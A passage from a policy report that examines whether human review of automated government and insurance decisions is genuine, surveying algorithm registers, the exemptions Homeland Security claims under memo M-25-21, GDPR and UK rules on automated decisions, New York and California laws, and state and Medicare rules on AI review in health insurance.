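The Canadian register also has limited coverage. It includes only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that condenses visa files for immigration officers, doesn't appear under that name. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, of which only 4%, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Some of these tools may not have needed one, but a reader looking for a particular tool's assessment will usually not find it.

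### Use by watchdogs and by the organisations themselves

Regulators, auditors and campaign groups have the expertise to question a vague entry, so they are the readers most likely to benefit from a register. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) draws on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people in the Netherlands, from public organisations that fill in registers and from oversight authorities and watchdogs that might use them. The organisations disclosed information selectively, and neither the authorities nor the watchdogs found the registers useful at the time.

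Nieuwenhuizen did find that filling in a register may benefit an organisation by making it more disciplined, because someone has to find out which algorithms it uses and whether it has safeguards. Nieuwenhuizen therefore calls registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" rather than a meaningful tool for transparency.

That is plausible for human review. An official who has to complete a field on human intervention may discover that nobody knows who checks the output. But the evidence comes from interviews and documents, and Nieuwenhuizen calls the effect potential. Measuring it would mean comparing review before and after registration, for instance in staffing, training or override rates. The effect also depends on how demanding the form is. An organisation can fill in the Dutch field by asserting that an official decides, without asking how that official works.

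*The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper, suggests why a register may satisfy so few readers. It analyses one entry from Rotterdam's municipal register using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The entry concerns Avola, software that turns the rules on welfare eligibility into a decision aid for caseworkers.

The method treats safety as a matter of control. People and institutions at each level control the level below through laws, instructions and procedures, and they need feedback from below to know whether these work. An analyst draws this hierarchy and looks for missing connections. With Avola, a caseworker might overrule the software when applying the law strictly would be unfair to someone. Managers need feedback to know whether caseworkers do this.

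Applied to human review, the method shows that most entries lack feedback, such as override rates, second reviews and complaints. A caseworker's power to overrule the software is a form of control, but without feedback neither the manager nor the public can tell whether that control works. The visa entry at least mentions a feedback channel, the comparison of decisions with advice, but gives no results from it.

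The paper presents a preliminary map and a plan for workshops with city staff and civil society groups, but no workshop results. Its more practical proposal is to stop expecting a register to be complete and instead use each entry to direct different readers to more detailed information held elsewhere in the organisation. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors had found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform, and critics considered it both too technical and not technical enough.

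### Do registers tell investigators where to look?

Defenders of registers similarly argue that an entry need not prove anything by itself if a journalist, an auditor or a litigant can use it to decide which system to investigate and which documents to request. The Dutch Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties wrote in its letter to parliament that the Dutch register, the Algoritmeregister, was meant mainly for citizens but increasingly served regulators and researchers. For a study of the register, researchers interviewed 50 people in May and June 2023 and identified journalists, regulators and civil society organisations among its audiences.

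The visa entry gives this argument some support. An applicant's lawyer can learn from it that the ministry compares officials' decisions with the software's advice, which the lawyer might not otherwise know. The lawyer can then ask much better questions than whether a human reviews the application. They can ask for the results of the comparison, the period they cover and what the ministry does about an official who always agrees with the software. They can also request the human rights assessment and ask which of the two statements about it is correct.

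However, register entries often point to documents that the public can't read. The ministry lists its data protection assessment as not public and its source code as not yet public. It does link to a public factsheet, and people can request its record of data processing. But readers can't open the documents that would show how officials use the advice.

In this case too, press reporting rather than the register drew parliament's attention to the tool. In April 2023, NRC and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports exposed the visa tool, which used what DutchNews.nl described as a secret algorithm. The ministry's own privacy chief had recommended dropping it. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, then sent the minister questions about the tool, including whether it was in the register.

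Parliament later obtained details that the entry doesn't contain. *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Bruins Slot, 2024) records an exchange between a member of parliament and the foreign minister about a report by the consultancy Privacy Management Partners. The consultants had judged the process proper under data protection law on the condition that it was not biased, but had written that they could not tell whether the algorithm was biased without a further statistical study.

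A register doesn't help people find a system that nobody has entered in it. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) carried a news agency report that the Dutch benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm with serious flaws. Since 2022 the agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that a personal adviser can help them. The national audit office criticised the algorithm in May 2025, partly because colleagues who investigate misuse could read the advisers' notes. Neither the auditors nor the newspaper de Volkskrant, which then reported that the algorithm was still in use, had a register entry to start from.

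Defenders of registers can fairly answer that this is an argument for making registration compulsory. A duty to register would help most if it also covered bought software and penalized omissions. It would give a more complete list of places to look, but it wouldn't show what reviewers do there.

### Canada's second version

Canada could improve on the Dutch form, because its own register is still a draft. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published the first version for consultation and collected public comments between January and March 2026, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. It has committed to publishing a second version by the end of 2026, and in June it reported that the draft was on schedule.

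Under the commitment, the register should eventually include how a system uses data, how its developers trained it, and the measures for quality assurance, accountability, success metrics, bias, privacy and security. Human oversight is not listed by name. A department could describe it under accountability or quality assurance, but could also fill in both with just the name of a responsible manager and a description of software tests.

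Scassa suggests recording whether a system has human oversight and at what point in the process it occurs. That would fill the most obvious gap, but nearly every department would report having oversight, as the Dutch ministry did.

A better field would contain measurements. The office in the earlier example might report that 14 officials spent about 20,000 hours on 120,000 cases last year and changed 3.95% of the recommendations. It might also report that an independent second review of 1,000 cases found that the officials had caught about 60% of the system's errors. A reader could then compare the staffing with the department's published accounts.

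Scassa cautions against overloading the register with data points and recommends making performance reports and audits easy to find from it. Collecting these figures would not be worth the effort for a small internal tool. They are easier to justify for systems that help decide about individuals, which Canada's directive already sorts into impact levels. The department could publish the full results separately and put only the figures, their date and a link in the entry. If it has never measured its reviewers, it should have to say so on the form, because an applicant or auditor can act on an admitted gap more easily than on a promise of meaningful intervention.

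## When does a claim of human review exempt a system from scrutiny?

A register or an audit can expose nominal review only if a rule requires the system to be registered or audited. Many rules apply only to systems that make a decision alone or supply the main basis for it. An organisation can therefore escape duties such as testing the system, publishing facts about it and giving people a way to appeal by saying that a person decides. Those duties would produce much of the evidence that outsiders need to check whether a person really decides.

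Suppose two offices use the same software to recommend refusing benefits. Officials in one read every file, while officials in the other approve whatever the software recommends. A rule about automated decisions should cover only the second office. But if each office classifies itself, both will report that a person decides, and the rule will cover neither.

### Homeland Security's exempt tools

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets administrative policy for US federal agencies, issued memo M-25-21 on AI. AI is "high-impact" under the memo if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to employment. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact,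 monitor it for harm, train the people who work with it, and provide fail-safes and an appeal process.

The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement. An agency can overcome the presumption by determining that the system's output is not a principal basis for a decision or action. It must document this determination, but only for its own chief AI officer.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, has used this option heavily. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counted 238 uses of AI in the department's January 2026 inventory. The department rated 55 as high-impact, 134 as not high-impact, and 49 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". It therefore exempted 47% of the 104 uses that it had rated or presumed high-impact. The department justified most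 of these exemptions by saying that the tool only supports a decision, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

| Tool | What it does | The department's reason for exempting it | What an outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Extracts addresses from records to produce leads for immigration officers | It outputs only standardised addresses | Whether officers check an address before they go there |
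| Autonomous Surveillance Tower | Detects people near the border and alerts agents | The AI "merely alerts" agents | Whether agents would have gone there without the alert |
| Consular Consolidated Database | Uses facial recognition to help officers detect visa fraud | It is an advanced search function | Whether officers look beyond the matches |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Not explained in press accounts of the change | None given | Why the department downgraded it |

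The reason for exempting the towers is the weakest of those given. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the alerts determine where agents go, because agents can't watch the whole border. The memo covers actions as well as decisions, and sending armed agents to a particular place is an action, even though an agent may dismiss a false alert and a person makes any arrest.

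Froude, who works for the legal group Democracy Forward, also argues that people can't judge an AI output independently once they have seen it. That argument would make almost any search tool high-impact. The memo's wording supports a narrower reading. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one. An agency could therefore have to classify a tool as high-impact even if its officers also weigh other evidence.

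The department already claimed this exemption under the Biden administration, whose 2024 memo used the same phrase. The department first presumed that all its immigration uses of AI affected people's rights, then reversed that presumption for many of them. It exempted what appears to be the same tower system because an agent reviewed the output before making a decision. In 2026 it still exempted the system but gave a different reason.

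An exemption also makes the claim of human review harder to check. Training is one of the memo's safeguards for high-impact AI, so when an agency exempts a tool because officers review its output, the memo no longer requires the agency to train those officers. FedScoop reports that when Customs and Border Protection downgraded Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity in the July 2026 update, it also erased the risk management information it had published. Some exempt tools don't need an entry at all, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify on a form that they use certain off-the-shelf products and requires them to list these individually only if they are high-impact.

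A high-impact rating doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. The department had used Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, since May 2025. It rated the app high-impact, but in January 2026 its immigration enforcement agency still had no completed impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process for it. The department filled in most of the missing information for its high-impact tools in July, three months after OMB's deadline.

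The chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security receives the department's exemption decisions. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that this officer can now also waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even its bans on particular uses. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department has not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

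### Article 22 and its British replacement

European data protection law uses the word "solely" where the American memo uses "a principal basis". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

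Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Regulators count human involvement only if it is meaningful, so merely having someone click "approve" doesn't exempt a system. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A bank employee's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

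The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Organisations may now generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the ICO's draft guidance treats solely automated decisions using such data as generally prohibited, except with explicit consent or, under further conditions, for a substantial public interest.

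This change probably makes false claims of human review less tempting. Under the old rule, a British lender that admitted its software alone refused loans had to qualify for an exception or stop doing so. It now has to provide the safeguards, which may cost less than employing people to pretend to review applications. For decisions that use sensitive data, however, whether a decision is lawful or prohibited can still depend on the claim.

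The ICO published its guidance on the new articles as a draft, open for comment until 29 May 2026. It plans to issue the final version with a revised impact assessment. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft positions may change and that a statutory code of practice is also due.

A decision such as freezing a bank account may seriously affect some people and not others. In its draft, the ICO encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify the people who won't be seriously affected. It could take the same approach to human involvement, encouraging organisations to provide the safeguards unless they can show that the review was meaningful.

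Without such a default, the applicant suffers the consequences of a wrong classification. If an employer tells an applicant that "a manager decided," the applicant has no particular reason to demand the safeguards for automated decisions, and may never learn that software scored the application.

Official figures on automation depend on the same self-classification. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the impact assessment for the draft, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. But its own inquiry into recruitment found that such labels were often wrong, so the true figure could be considerably higher. In a government survey cited in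 the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but these answers don't show how well anyone checked.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. It requires an independent auditor to check each tool for bias every year, a rule the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

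The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early results, the city's rules limit this to an employer that:

- relies only on the tool's score, ranking or similar output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion; or
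- uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

The weighting test is easy to avoid. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and a manager's ratings of the CV and the interview 35% each. On a literal reading, the law doesn't apply. But if the software's scores range from 0 to 100 and the manager gives nearly everyone between 60 and 70, the manager's two ratings together can separate those candidates by at most seven points. The software then determines which of two of them ranks higher whenever its scores for them differ by more than about 23 points.

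For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, some may have sent notices by email, and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them because of their managers' role. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Two employers could use identical software but have different duties because they describe their hiring processes differently.

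The freedom to opt out may also distort the published results. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold below which a ratio is usually taken as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't cover them.

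Enforcement depends on complaints, and the city asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type. A candidate who received no notice will rarely know either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

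- The city misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, so they never reached the responsible department.
- The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That would be an improvement, because checking published audits can't identify an employer that published nothing. But even full compliance would reveal little about human review, because the audits compare selection rates by sex and race and don't test whether a manager reads the applications.

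### California's inventory goes from none to six

A 2023 California law requires an annual inventory of systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so an agency can't avoid reporting a system simply by saying that a person decides. In the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies responded and none reported a high-risk system, but that result is now out of date.

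CalMatters (2025) showed why this was implausible. The corrections department was scoring most prisoners on their risk of reoffending, and in late 2020 the employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software scored claims for fraud. The state later confirmed about 600,000 of those claims as legitimate. Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, said it was up to agencies to interpret the law and that his department didn't know which algorithms they used. The inventory didn't include reasons for individual answers, so it is unclear how many agencies relied on human review and how many had overlooked a system.

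KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the technology department questioned agencies more closely for the second inventory. This time four agencies reported eight systems: six in use, one in development and one that the state university had abandoned. The six include COMPAS, which the corrections department has used for at least a decade, so the new inventory reflects a change in the state's reporting much more than a change in its practice.

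The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) also shows what agencies disclose about reviewers once a law covers decision support:

- The employment department states that people review all the output of its fraud detection software. It gives no review times, staffing or override rate.
- Parole agents can override a tool that recommends penalties for parole violations, but must identify factors that justify the change. The corrections department compiles a report on overrides, partly to monitor whether agents adhere to the tool. It hasn't put the figures in the inventory.
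- The corrections department cannot change a prisoner's automated reoffending score. A score of five, the highest, excludes the prisoner from its community reentry programmes. Prisoners who want to appeal must go to the county that reported their criminal history.

The last entry is the most informative because it identifies a consequential score that the department's staff can't correct. A lawyer or journalist can at least learn from the parole entry that an override report exists. But agents who know that the department uses the report to check adherence may hesitate to override, as advisers in the Polish job centres did.

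In screening systems, the technology department asks agencies whether they used a system's output for immediate decisions or as part of "a more comprehensive review process". This question could weaken the law's broad coverage, because an agency could answer by pointing to a human reviewer, even though the law covers systems that only assist one. There is little sign that agencies have done this so far. Six agencies withdrew seven systems that they had first reported as high-risk, but most of these look harmless, such as traffic research software and a cybersecurity tool.

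### The gains and costs of wider coverage

Canada's directive also covers partial automation. The British transparency standard covers tools with a "significant influence" on public decisions, and its register listed more than 100 systems by November 2025. Under such rules, an organisation has to describe its human review in an entry and can't use it as a reason not to publish one. The description may be vague or wrong, but outsiders know which system to ask about.

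Wider coverage doesn't work unless someone questions the answers. California's definition was the same in both years, yet the count went from none to six. New York City's government has a similar weakness in tracking its own AI, since it relies on city agencies to report their tools (City & State, 2026).

The cost depends heavily on what the law requires of each system. When a California legislator proposed risk assessments for systems that make consequential decisions, legislative staff estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with ongoing costs in the billions. Even $200 million spread over six systems would be more than $33 million each. Either the estimates were far too high, the bill would have covered many more systems, or the inventory is still missing most of them. An inventory entry costs much less because it requires a survey response and perhaps a meeting.

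Broad definitions also cover trivial tools. Software that sorts an inbox can assist a decision, and listing such tools would make the important ones harder to find. A sensible compromise is to require a short public entry for every system that helps decide about individuals, and expensive assessments only for systems whose human review is absent or unproven.

### Does any of these laws require proof?

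Supporters of the exemption can argue that lighter duties reward organisations for keeping people in charge. A careful human decision already gives the affected person some protection, and regulators have limited time. If software only finds documents that an official then reads, a full impact assessment may add little. This argument depends on whether regulators can distinguish an official who reads the documents from one who approves everything.

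| Rule | Claim that avoids the duties | Who judges the claim first | Evidence required beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21, for presumed high-impact uses | The output is not a principal basis | The agency | A written explanation to its own chief AI officer |
| GDPR Article 22 and UK Article 22A | A person is meaningfully involved | The organisation | None that it must file with the regulator |
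| New York City's Local Law 144 | The tool doesn't substantially assist or replace discretion | The employer | None |
| California's inventory law | The system doesn't assist or replace a significant human decision | The agency | A reason, if it withdraws a system it had reported |

None of these rules requires a measured catch rate, a sample of reviewed cases or an independent test before the exemption applies. An organisation may have to defend its claim if a regulator investigates, but by then the system may have affected thousands of people.

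US guidance on federal hiring comes closest to requiring proof of human review. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains how the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interprets M-25-21. Under that interpretation, human review alone doesn't exempt a tool from being treated as high-impact. The agency using the tool must have records showing that an official's independent judgement, not the AI's output, justified the decision. If officials in practice approve outputs without examining the underlying record, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact, regardless of its procedures.

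The guidance also describes what this would look like in an applicant's file. When software recommends rejecting someone, the official should verify the reasons against the application. If the official only restates the software's reasons, the software counts as high-impact. For software that screens CVs, the agency should test accuracy by sampling, especially among rejections. An auditor could check all of this by reading a few dozen files.

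But agencies don't have to show outsiders that they meet these standards. On OPM's model form, they describe the workflow, which they can do before anyone has reviewed an application. The guidance covers only hiring, gives applicants no enforceable rights, and begins with a warning that agencies may be using too little AI. Homeland Security's reasons for exempting ELITE and the towers would probably fail the guidance's standard, since they describe what the software produces, not how officers reach an independent judgement.

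An exemption that requires no proof doesn't reward real review. In the earlier example, an office that needed 14 reviewers saved about $800,000 a year by employing only two. Suppose the legal duties would cost it another $100,000. If the office can avoid them by asserting that people decide, it saves $100,000 with either 14 reviewers or two, so nominal review is still about $800,000 cheaper. If it had to pass a test with seeded cases first, it would earn the exemption only when properly staffed, and nominal review would be about $700,000 cheaper. Requiring proof would therefore reward real review, but in this example the reward would be far too small to pay for the other 12 reviewers.

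An exemption should also lapse if the human review that justifies it lapses. OPM's model form commits an agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that its review controls aren't working, but the guidance doesn't require an independent audit to check this. Staffing for review can change quickly. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

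## What must American health insurers record and report about human review?

In American health insurance, human review is often a legal duty rather than a way to avoid other duties. If an insurer refuses to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorization), the patient can contest the decision, pay the bill or go without.

### What state laws make checkable

*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF, covers state laws enacted by 28 April 2026. Almost all of them regulate how insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. These laws and related bills differ widely in how much evidence of human review they make available to outsiders.

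| Duty | Examples | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician must make the refusal | California's SB 1120, Iowa's HF 2635, a law in Illinois | Whether the insurer assigned a qualified person |
| A medical director must review the refusal personally and sign it | Arizona's HB 2175 | Who signed, and how many refusals that person signed |
| The insurer must publish approval and denial statistics | Utah's SB 319 | The share of requests it refused |
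| The regulator may inspect the use of automated systems | A law in Texas | Whatever the regulator asks to see |

California's law has applied since January 2025, and Arizona's since July 2026. Requiring that a clinician make the decision leaves the least evidence, because a refusal looks the same whether the review was careful or nominal. Arizona's signature requirement at least lets a regulator count signatures. If one medical director signed 500 refusals in a day, the number alone would be reason to doubt that the director had read the files.

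Statistics on approvals and denials combine the effects of the software and the human reviewers. If an insurer's software recommends denying 20% of requests and its clinicians overturn a quarter of those recommendations, the insurer would report a denial rate of 15%. Another insurer whose software recommends denying 15%, and whose clinicians overturn none, would report the same rate.

KFF groups the laws' requirements into seven themes, and reporting review times or override rates is not among them. KFF's overview could omit a clause in a single statute, but such reporting is clearly not a common requirement.

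State laws also leave out many patients. Most workers with insurance through their employer are in plans where the employer itself pays the medical claims, and federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws, which could remove some existing duties.

### Florida's record of each refusal

A bill in Florida, HB 527, shows what a more detailed record could look like, whatever its fate in the legislature. Under the second committee version, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), a person would have to do three things before refusing or reducing a claim that AI had helped to process:

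1. Analyse the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI.
2. Review the accuracy of the AI's output.
3. Determine that the claim isn't payable, or that the insurer should pay less.

The insurer would have to record that person's name, title, business address and unique identifier, the date and time of the decision, and the basis for it, including any information the AI supplied. The letter to the patient would give the identifier instead of the name and include a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

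An examiner could use these records to expose mass approval of the software's refusals. If one reviewer's identifier appears on 600 refusals in an eight-hour shift, that reviewer spent at most 48 seconds on each, on average. This calculation uses only the number of refusals and the length of the shift, so batch approval and idle screens hardly distort it.

An insurer could hide the problem by spreading the 600 refusals over ten people's identifiers, which would make it seem possible that each refusal got eight minutes of review. The examiner would then have to check whether those ten people were at work and what else they did that day.

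The design has several gaps:

- **Overrides:** The listed records cover only refusals and reductions. A reviewer who rejects the software's advice and pays the claim in full need not leave an entry, so an examiner couldn't calculate an override rate.
- **Reading time:** The insurer would record when the reviewer decided, but not when the reviewer opened the file.
- **Expertise:** The reviewer needs legal authority to adjust or deny claims, but doesn't have to be a clinician.
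- **Prior authorization:** The bill covers claims and never mentions prior authorization, so it might not apply when an insurer refuses a treatment in advance.

The second version may also have narrowed the bill by dropping algorithms. The previous version covered them as well as AI and machine learning, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). An insurer whose software follows fixed rules could now argue that it doesn't use AI and has no duty to keep the records, although the bill defines AI broadly. Mass refusals don't require AI. KFF describes a federal case against a claims administrator that allegedly refused claims automatically in bulk, perhaps without using AI.

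State regulators could see the full records if they chose to examine an insurer, but insurers wouldn't have to file them regularly. Each patient would see only the reviewer's identifier in their own letter. Lawyers or journalists who collected many letters could count how often an identifier appeared on the same date, which would give a minimum for that reviewer's workload that day.

The fines might not deter a large company. For workers' compensation insurers, they could reach $20,000 for a wilful violation and a total of $100,000 for all wilful violations arising from the same action. That limit is an eighth of the $800,000 a year that the office in the earlier example saved by employing two reviewers instead of 14. Other insurers would face the general penalties in Florida's insurance code, which include losing their licence.

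### Federal figures measure waiting time

A 2024 federal rule requires some insurers to publish prior authorization statistics every year, starting in March 2026. The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that replace traditional Medicare), Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and insurers on the federal marketplace. They must report the shares of requests they approved, refused, and approved after an appeal, as well as the average and median time from request to decision.

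Like the review times in the study of code changes, that time includes waiting in a queue, so it is little guide to how long clinicians spend reading files. If an insurer's clinicians stopped reading files, the insurer would probably clear its queue faster and its published time would improve.

### What Medicare promised in its AI pilot

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services in its first year, including some steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. One technology company in each state uses AI or similar tools to review requests. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

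CMS has described the clinician's role in three different ways. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) allows software to approve requests but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. In its answers to common questions, CMS goes further and promises that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation against coverage. The contractors' manual, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), requires them to have a clinician or clinical reviewer conduct a medical review and "confirm" that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria.

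The difference matters because a clinician who confirms a refusal starts from the software's answer, which risks automation bias, while one who makes the recommendation can start from the medical record. The guide sets no minimum review time or staffing level, and doesn't protect clinicians who disagree with the software. The contractors' participation agreements take precedence over the guide and could add such terms. According to a CMS fact sheet, the contractors employ the reviewing clinicians.

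The promise doesn't cover every request that fails. Contractors can dismiss a request that has an invalid patient number or missing billing information, and they don't review dismissed requests for medical necessity. The doctor can submit a corrected request, but the patient has to wait.

### How the contractors earn money

CMS pays contractors a share of the spending they avert. The guide's formula for each qualifying refusal of a prior authorization request is:

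payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's typical spending when it pays for that treatment in the area. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary before the pilot. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

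For a treatment with a benchmark of $10,000 and a 3% discount, a contractor earns $2,425 per refusal with the highest score, about $2,183 with the lowest, and nothing for an approval with either score. A contractor that fell from the highest score to the lowest could make up the loss with about 11% more qualifying refusals. Medicare's regular contractors have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews, according to a Congressional Record text reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

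CMS argues that its payment rules discourage wrong refusals. Contractors bear the cost of reviewing a request again each time a doctor resubmits it. They receive only one payment per patient for a series of refusals, and they lose it if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits contractors' decisions and can expel a contractor that is often wrong.

These safeguards help, but the financial ones work mainly when somebody contests the refusal. If a patient gives up after a mistaken refusal, the contractor keeps its payment unless an audit catches the error, and even then the main penalty is a lower quality score. The contractor also decides any resubmission, and loses its payment if it approves the request. These incentives make it more important to check whether clinicians are free to disagree with the software, though they don't show that any contractor has pressured its clinicians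 to refuse treatment.

### Letters from the regulator

Most of what outsiders know about the pilot's early months comes from records obtained through a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages.

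The October release includes letters from CMS to four of the six contractors. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the main complaints:

| Contractor | State | What CMS complained about |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extension |
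| Zyter | Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of denials that raised questions |

Genzeon took full responsibility and reported that it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and wrote that its technical problems "did not affect the clinical review process". CMS also required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan after it missed the 72-hour decision limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

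The letters show that CMS supervises its contractors and that it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But most of the complaints concern delays, paperwork and broken technology. Only the one about Virtix's denials concerns the quality of the decisions. Doctors notice and complain when no answer comes, but nominal review can produce a prompt and complete letter, so it wouldn't lead to the same complaints.

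Deadlines can encourage contractors to accept whatever the software recommends, because that is the fastest way to clear hundreds of overdue cases. Innovaccer's shortcut favoured patients. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. This didn't break the promise of human review, which covers only refusals.

### What the records reveal about the reviewers

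EFF's September summary and Hanson's account of the letters give no figures for the number of clinicians, the minutes they spent on a file or how often they overruled the software.

| Question | What the published accounts and CMS's rules establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How many reviewers? | Clinicians work for the contractors | How many there are, and their hours |
| How much time? | Decisions are due within three days, and one request waited 83 days | How long anyone spent reading a file |
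| How much authority? | A clinician must confirm a refusal on medical grounds | Whether clinicians overrule the software, and what happens if they do |
| How accurate? | CMS audits decisions and scores the contractors | How many wrong recommendations the clinicians catch |

The number of clinicians alone would let auditors estimate the longest an average review could have lasted. EFF reports that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 3,300 hours, the work of roughly nine clinicians reviewing for 120 hours a month. If the contractors had only two such clinicians in total, they could not have averaged much more than two minutes per review.

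According to its case page, EFF has published applications from 66 companies, including the six that CMS chose. CMS's application form asked each company to describe its staffing structure for clinicians, so the applications may show what the companies planned in 2025. An auditor could compare those plans with the companies' 2026 payrolls.

CMS may also hold useful logs. When a contractor reviews a claim after treatment, it must send a medical review log to the regular Medicare contractor for auditing. The guide doesn't specify what the log contains, and it doesn't require one for prior authorization. The request for applications lists other data that CMS may collect, such as the number of refusals, the time taken to reach a decision and how often contractors reverse their own decisions.

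Members of Congress have asked for some of these figures. In a June 2026 letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), they requested the average, median and distribution of the time from request to decision, and the numbers of approvals, refusals and dismissals. According to Healthcare Dive, they also asked how often doctors got a refusal overturned by discussing it with one of the contractor's clinicians, and when CMS would release its audits. The times would measure how long patients waited, but the audits would be more useful for judging the reviewers, particularly if CMS published its method.

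### Do high refusal rates show nominal review?

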